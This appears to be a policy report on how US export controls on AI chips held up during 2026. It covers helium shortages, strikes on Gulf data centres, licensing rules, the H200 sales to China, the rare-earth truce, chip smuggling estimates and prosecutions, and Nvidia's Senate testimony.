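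Smaller chipmakers had more trouble. Many make older, cheaper chips and don't have recycling equipment. A Taiwanese industry expert told Simorre in April that these firms already faced longer delivery times and much higher costs, and that some had shrinking profit margins. The US chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

Some early predictions had been much worse. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reported on 21 March that shortages would start to take effect within weeks and threaten the chip supply chains behind the AI boom. A month later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*, wrote that the war had created a "$650 billion problem". Hutcheson, by contrast, citing the industry's past disasters, argued that it would cope.

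So far, Hutcheson has been right about advanced chips. The alarm about helium itself was justified, since prices jumped and the interruption lasted for months. But it was a mistake to assume that a large loss of helium would mean a large loss of AI chips, because AI chipmakers were among the buyers best able to pay for what was left.

The optimists' case also became stronger over time, because advanced chip production held up even after the truce collapsed and the interruption to shipments continued for months. Before the truce collapsed, when Petroni and Orru wrote on 25 June that the expected crunch "never materialized", Qatar was preparing to resume shipments, and readers could reasonably have credited the industry's success to a short war.

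Some of Simorre's industry sources thought that if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, manufacturers might favour their most profitable customers and leave carmakers and consumer electronics companies short. That point has only just arrived, so it is too early to know whether they were right. It will also be hard to tell how much of any shortage is due to helium, because AI demand was already taking memory and factory capacity away from ordinary electronics.

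The war offers only limited reassurance about losing Taiwan's chip production. Taiwan bought almost all of its helium from Qatar, but Qatar made only about 30% of the world's supply, and purified helium from Texas works just as well. If TSMC's factories stopped, even the richest buyers would have to compete for the roughly 10% of advanced fabrication capacity at other companies, and a chip designed for TSMC's process cannot go straight into production at Samsung.

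### Strikes on data centres

Helium shortages threaten the supply of new chips, and attacks on data centres threaten those already installed. Strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March and April. Much of Amazon's cloud business is ordinary computing, such as running websites and company databases, so the strikes did not necessarily destroy any controlled AI chips. But the same weapons could also reach AI clusters in those countries.

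This is a problem for the US policy of licensing large clusters of AI chips to Gulf allies. The features that make large training sites easy for regulators to detect also make them easy for attackers to find, and one site might hold chips worth billions of dollars. An attacker could make the chips useless without destroying them, by cutting off their electricity, cooling or network connections.

Recovery would also be harder for an AI developer than for most cloud customers. A company with copies of its data elsewhere can move its website to another region if that region has spare machines. Spare AI chips were hard to find in large numbers in 2026, so a developer that lost a training cluster might have to wait a long time for replacements. American companies would bear much of the loss, because most of the AI chips exported to allies go to these companies' data centres.

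An attack on Gulf data centres would probably have little effect on the balance of computing power between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's figures, countries other than these two received only about 18% of the AI computing power produced since 2022, and the Gulf's share is part of that. If a much larger share goes to the Gulf under future licences, the same attack would weaken the American lead more.

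The chips would also be hard to account for after a strike. If an owner reported that 500 had been destroyed, officials would need to match serial numbers with what was left in the building, possibly while the area was still under attack. Otherwise, someone could remove working chips, list them as destroyed and sell them to a smuggler. An honest owner might ask to move the surviving servers to a safer country, and BIS would then have to approve a new location quickly or leave valuable chips in danger.

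A licence could settle some of these questions in advance by requiring the owner to keep a list of serial numbers outside the country, report losses within a few days, and name a backup site that BIS has already approved. These terms would give officials a way to distinguish destroyed chips from missing ones, though they would not protect a building from a drone.

The strikes also show that exporting chips to a completely trustworthy ally is not necessarily safe, because the chips could still be lost in an attack. Export licensing tries to judge whether a buyer will misuse chips or pass them on, but for very large clusters it makes sense to consider air defences and backup power too.

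### What happened to chip licences in the Gulf

In response to the war, BIS might have paused shipments to countries under attack, or approved them faster to support allies that were helping the United States. It might also have added security conditions to new licences.

There is little evidence on whether the war changed Gulf chip licences or caused controlled chips to be damaged, moved or lost. Simorre, Petroni and Orru, and Marketplace mention none of these, but they were writing about gas and helium, so their omission is weak evidence about licensing. Such changes could also go unreported, because BIS does not normally publish individual licence decisions, and data centre owners have commercial and security reasons to keep their losses quiet.

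US export controls on AI chips stayed legally in force throughout the war, but it is much less certain that licensing still worked in practice in the Gulf. To show that it did, BIS or the data centre owners would need to compare the chips licensed before the war with those still at their approved sites, and explain any that were missing.

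## Do export licences hold when a rival can retaliate?

The Iran war interrupted supplies to chip factories as a side effect. A country that makes something American industry needs could also cut off supplies on purpose to get export controls lifted. China is the main target of US chip controls, and it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals go into magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

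Since 2025 the Chinese government has restricted exports of rare earths and other materials, and the US government has suspended one of its export controls and loosened another. But companies still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to more countries, and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How a licence works

The exporter first has to classify the chip. BIS gives each type of controlled product a number, and the main one for AI chips is 3A090. Whether a chip falls under it depends largely on a score called total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

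Designers know these figures, so an honest one can classify its chips without help from abroad, but a dishonest one could order an AI chip from a factory and describe it as something else. Factories and packaging firms must therefore presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Companies in Taiwan do much of the checking.

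Next, the exporter must establish where the chip is going and who will use it. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the strictest rules apply to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For AI chips, the parent company's home country matters too, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people who need licences for a wide range of American goods. To apply these rules, exporters need ownership records, which are often in countries that don't publish them. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) told BIS that getting chipmakers to check their customers properly remained a challenge.

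BIS staff then review the application, normally with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh the risks of each sale, which takes more information and judgement. Pressure from senior officials can easily affect this step. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200 AI chip for China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

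Export licences usually come with conditions, and those for the H200, an older Nvidia AI chip, are unusually detailed. Tang and Tran (2026) list them in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Besides the certification on factory capacity that CNAS doubts, the exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders. It must also identify the people who will use the chips, including remote users, and prevent unauthorised resale. The chips must also pass through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

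Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. At that limit, China would get a third of the two countries' combined supply. Because the cap is a ratio, it would allow fewer new sales to China if a shortage reduced American deliveries, and BIS would not have to rewrite it during a crisis.

The buyer's duties after delivery are the hardest to enforce. Tang and Tran point out that Chinese buyers can move chips after import or use shell companies to hide the real user, and that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. American prosecutors can pursue smugglers within their reach, but BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to check a data centre in China. Beijing would have even less reason to cooperate during a trade dispute.

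### Rules that changed before anyone enforced them

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that until then companies could not be sure whether parts that restated older guidance still applied.

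The next reversal concerned China directly. On 8 December 2025, a few weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. On 13 January 2026 BIS moved licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

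This was a large concession. Tang and Tran describe the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, as about six times less powerful than the H200. They cite an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

Members of Congress objected quickly. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned at a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week after BIS changed the policy, his committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

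### How many H200s reached China

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026). But on 19 November Mast used a power under export-control law to publish BIS's licence records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records showed that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

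Kessler was talking about shipments and Mast about approvals, so both could have been right. But anyone who heard only Kessler's statement would have badly underestimated what BIS was permitting. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, the licences covered more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

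Most of those chips did not reach mainland China, because the Chinese government had its own import controls. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under case-by-case import licences. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

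Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping. At the H100's release price, that would buy only about 70,000 chips. The figure of 600,000 may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sales.

Chinese officials had several reasons to restrict purchases of the chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that regulators approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones. Tang and Tran expected Beijing to use the H200 as a stopgap while its own industry grew, which would defeat the American aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

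For much of 2026, Chinese import policy kept out chips that US export licensing had let through. This is poor evidence that licensing still worked, because the Chinese government could reverse that policy. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there have already cleared US export controls. If a crisis stopped new supplies, Chinese officials could quickly let them into the mainland. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 600,000 H200s would add about 30% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

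### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its next major rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it was an "interim final" rule, which let BIS skip much of the usual process. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

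The rule mainly targets remote access, since a Chinese company does not have to import AI chips if it can rent them from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

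"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. That is the combined score of about 760 H100s, which would have cost $26 million at their release price. At 40% of their top speed, they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from quickly training a leading model at one unlicensed site.

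The company might try to split its work between several sites. Tang and Tran's working group warned that customers could spread a large job over about ten clusters, each too small to attract attention. BIS counts linked data centres as one, which blocks the most efficient way of doing this. This rule helps less against a company that rents from ten unconnected providers to run a finished model for its users, because running a model is much easier to divide than training one.

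The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer has to get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". If factories stopped making chips, licensing that covers some installed chips would be more useful than licensing that covers only new ones. But BIS has to learn who the customers are, and it relies on data centre owners and exporters to investigate them.

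A separate part of the rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. US companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Amazon can expand in Thailand more easily than a Thai competitor. A Thai industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19 could raise* (2026) expected that local data centres would face higher costs and delays, and that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand would consider Chinese chips instead.

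The exemption favours companies that US courts can reach and that already report to BIS, so officials would have fewer unfamiliar owners to investigate in an emergency. But BIS also needs help from the governments of the five countries, whose companies bear most of the cost.

BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. It could also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Some of these penalties would be hard to use in a shortage, which would make the threat less believable. Malaysia, for instance, packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, so restricting imports from it could deprive American manufacturers of parts.

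### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of the United States pausing a control under Chinese pressure. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. It extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on the list.

The two governments had agreed a truce on tariffs that May but still disagreed over export controls. Since April, China had required licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. In October it announced controls on five more, and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same method to control foreign-made chips.

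Trump and Xi met at the end of October and agreed to ease the dispute. The US government suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October controls. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The same day, BIS extended its own suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that the two governments were formalising the truce before an expected meeting between the presidents.

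Suspending the affiliates rule probably made little difference to AI chips. Any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence to buy an advanced AI chip, whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. The rule would have mattered more for chipmaking equipment and other goods without such a broad restriction. China kept the licence requirements it introduced in April, so it can still delay shipments of some of the most important rare earths without breaking the truce.

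China also paused a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and military equipment. China had announced the ban in December 2024, a day after BIS tightened its controls on chips and memory, so the ban was retaliation for export controls in particular.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licences for advanced AI chips going to China | In force, with easier review for the H200 and similar chips |
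| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US remote-access rule | In force, but existing providers have until 17 February 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

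The remote-access rule tested the truce while both suspensions were in place. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). The warning came days before a Xi–Trump summit (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A week later, however, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

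So BIS could tighten AI chip controls without China immediately ending the truce. But the Chinese government may not have accepted the new rule. It loses little from a two-month extension and can threaten the same ban again in January, shortly before existing data centres have to get their licences.

### How the Nexperia dispute stopped car plants

Retaliation can also hurt industries unrelated to AI. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips used in almost every car. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025, the day BIS published that rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's management was moving technology and assets abroad.

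A Dutch court then removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China, where Nexperia packaged about 70% of its output, banned exports of the company's chips. Carmakers could not quickly approve substitutes. By the end of the month Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada.

China began exempting civilian shipments in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The company remained divided. In November 2026 Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). That month a Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China (Global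 Times, 2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia planned to look for investors willing to buy a stake (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

The Dutch action shows how quickly a government can come under pressure when retaliation closes factories, although it was a dispute over who controlled a company and BIS had not refused anyone a licence. Dutch officials had legal power over the headquarters, but most of the finished chips came from a plant in China. A licence refusal could put an American or European government in the same position if China responded by withholding a cheap part that local factories needed.

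### Does bargaining weaken the controls or keep them alive?

Critics argue that the US government now treats export controls as something to trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes former officials' concerns about exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue. The United States had previously refused to negotiate with China on such terms. The 25% tariff on H200s brings in revenue, and the two governments suspended the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls for the same period. The Treasury's role in writing the November rule also suggests that trade officials strongly influence BIS.

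On this view, even the November rule may be temporary, because publishing it days before a summit gave the American side something new to offer. Like the affiliates rule, which BIS suspended after less than six weeks, it is an interim final rule. That procedure lets BIS act quickly in an emergency, but it also makes it easy to create a rule and then give it up in negotiations.

The opposing argument is that controls last because officials can adjust them. The Diffusion Rule applied worldwide and angered both American companies and US allies, and BIS abandoned it without ever enforcing it. The narrower 2022 licence requirement has outlasted a change of president, a chip shortage, a war in the Gulf and China's restrictions on rare earths. Even the H200 decision kept the licence requirement, so BIS could tighten its review again without a new law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes that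 policy as more flexible but notes that applicants must also provide more information.

Flexibility is a good explanation for why licensing has survived in law, but it does not explain why BIS loosened the controls when it did. If officials had been responding mainly to new evidence about security risks, the affiliates rule and China's rare-earth controls would have no obvious reason to share an expiry date. The H200 case is less clear, because Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of revenue could have led to the same decision without Chinese pressure.

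The parts of the system that gave way most easily were new and broad, and few companies had yet reorganised their business around them. The older core of the AI chip controls has held up better, but the H200 approvals show that BIS can severely weaken it while leaving the licence requirement in force. Tang and Tran add that the US government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capabilities, slow their growth or only shape the conditions in which they develop. Without a stated aim, officials can describe almost any concession as a minor adjustment.

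The deadlines in early 2027 will help distinguish between the two explanations. If BIS enforces the remote-access rule in February despite Chinese threats to withhold materials, the case for flexibility will be much stronger. If it suspends the rule in return for a few more months of rare earth supplies, Chinese officials will have good reason to repeat the threat whenever BIS writes a new rule.

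## Could enforcement cope with a surge in smuggling?

A licence requirement limits China's computing power only if officials can stop unlicensed shipments. Researchers estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and US prosecutors did not announce the largest case over those shipments until March 2026. In a sudden surge, most of the chips would probably get through, and investigators would catch some of the people responsible a year or two later. It is less certain that a shortage would cause a surge, because smugglers would also find it harder to get chips.

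### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the figure as over 450,000 but does not name its source. The best match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 466,000 chips reached China over the two years, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.09 million. An earlier figure of 452,000 from the analyst Aqib Zakaria measures computing power in H100s, and Zakaria's count of actual chips was 378,000.

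Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled into China using evidence from both the exporting and receiving ends of the trade. At the export end, it counted the diverted or missing chips listed in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate was equivalent to about 530,000 H100s.

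Epoch AI's estimate depends most on how much smuggling it assumes went unnoticed. It put the share that investigators and journalists had found at between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%. The middle value is an informed guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave about 700,000 H100s for the two years. Combining this with the other calculation gave the median of 660,000.

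CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Some of the evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

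The three estimates are fairly close but not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese end of its calculation on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter has good reason to misdeclare them. If each chip cost about $31,000, as in the largest US case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent around 100,000 chips. Ordinary errors in trade statistics could explain part of the gap.

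### Why the known cases are only a minimum

Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the total amount of chip smuggling, which he compared to an iceberg. The count leaves out schemes that no investigator or journalist has found, as well as those still under secret investigation.

Epoch AI is more cautious and calls its tally of known cases "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. It is still almost certain that the true total is higher. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee provides good evidence for this. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, and each network showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. That is at least $800 million of trade when US prosecutors had not announced any case of that size.

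Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power grew faster, tripling over the same period, because smugglers had started to move Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### The main prosecutions

The largest case concerns AI servers that Super Micro, an American company, builds with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and the former head of its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that was mostly buying for customers in China. According to Epoch AI, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages of the indictment suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

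EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They now allege that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch AI had counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases separately in April, so its list may include some chips twice.

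In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to the Justice Department. The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against the heads of technology companies in Virginia and New York, who allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

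On 1 October 2026, agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

| Case | Value | Countries other than the US and China | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (New York) | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary | Taiwan, Singapore and others in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea. Liaw pleads not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is at large in Taiwan |
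| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | At least $160 million, including attempts | None named, apart from a logistics firm in Hong Kong | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have charged two others |
| Greg Lui (California) | Over $300 million | Unnamed third countries | Arrested and charged |

These values don't show how much computing power China gained. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China. The $160 million includes attempted exports, and US authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, according to the Dallas Express.

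Other cases are smaller. In Florida, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor never completed a property deal and bought AI chips for China. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors charged nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

In most of the cases, a company that looks legitimate buys the chips and sends them to a country with looser rules, where someone ships them on. In one Los Angeles case the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not then require a licence. BIS closed that gap in November 2026 with its five-country licence rule.

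The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known smuggling. If all smuggling is this concentrated, investigators could stop much of it by finding a few large rings. But large rings are also the easiest to notice, so the list may undercount smaller sellers. Reporters from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal each found between 70 and 100 sellers in China in 2024, many of them dealing in dozens or hundreds of chips.

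### What BIS has to work with

BIS has a small budget for the amount of trade it polices. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, when it had between 500 and 600 staff to write and enforce controls and license exports of everything from machine tools to chips. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were allegedly worth 13 times that year's budget. BIS does get help from other agencies, including the FBI and Pentagon investigators, who worked on the Lui case.

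Besides limited money, enforcement is difficult because American companies design most AI chips but factories abroad make them, so many chips never pass through a US port where agents could stop them. A chip may also go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and end-use checks. Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying that nobody should expect these methods to stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and break up large rings.

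Investigating and charging suspected smugglers can take a long time. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singapore's police that June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead, and its first charges to mention Megaspeed came about 18 months after the visit. The delay looks shorter in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors brought charges about ten months after the alleged shipments of April and May 2025, and BIS had put a hold on sales to the intermediary well before the charges.

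Members of Congress suspect that officials have not tried hard enough. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a legal power to demand enforcement records for the AI chip controls, which she said the administration had failed to carry out (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). In November, House Democrats asked whether anyone had halted the Megaspeed inquiry. The Justice and Commerce departments replied with the timeline above. It does not suggest that the inquiry stopped, but it leaves a long period unexplained.

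### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive by the end of November 2026 and testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

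In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. He has since told Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go later. Nvidia sells the chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres, according to ANI's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026).

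Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inspections had accounted for only about 86,000. Senators repeatedly asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about the company. He said Nvidia learned of the US investigation in 2024, later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed (AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy.

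Huang did not say how many chips had gone to China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this the most important thing the hearings needed to establish. McGuire also argues that there were plenty of warning signs. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres, yet went on to buy billions of dollars of AI chips. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, it reportedly kept getting Nvidia chips from other companies.

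Nvidia could see that its inspectors had not found 50,000 chips, and that gap is hard to blame on a complicated supply chain. Huang is right, though, that a chip designer can't see everything that happens after a sale.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia had already begun to change its compliance system before the hearing. According to Nvidia, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, which has three directors and will meet at least quarterly. On 30 November Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence, and said its chief security officer would report directly to Huang. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, notes that the compliance chief was originally going to report to a board committee. Under the final plan, the compliance chief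 will report to both Huang and the board. Nvidia had not yet filled the post.

Nvidia will also require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming where chips are. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the end of November, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The requirement would also miss a buyer that claimed to be in another business, as Janford Realtor allegedly did.

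Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". McGuire concludes instead that it is risky to leave enforcement to companies that profit from sales. The risk will grow when demand falls and Nvidia no longer has other customers waiting for the same chips.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler pays 100 for a chip and can resell it in China for 150. If officials seize a share *s* of shipments, the smuggler receives 150 × (1 − *s*) on average for every 100 spent, and breaks even when *s* = 1 − 100/150, or 33%. At a resale price of 250, the break-even seizure rate rises to 60%.

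Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips typically resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It lists two deals with enough detail to calculate a markup. In one, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in the other, chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million.

| Resale price if the chip cost 100 | Basis | Share officials must seize |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | $180 million deal | 22% |
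| 150 | Low end of the typical range | 33% |
| 200 | High end of the typical range | 50% |
| 206 | $50 million deal | 51% |
| 250 | Hypothetical price in a severe shortage | 60% |

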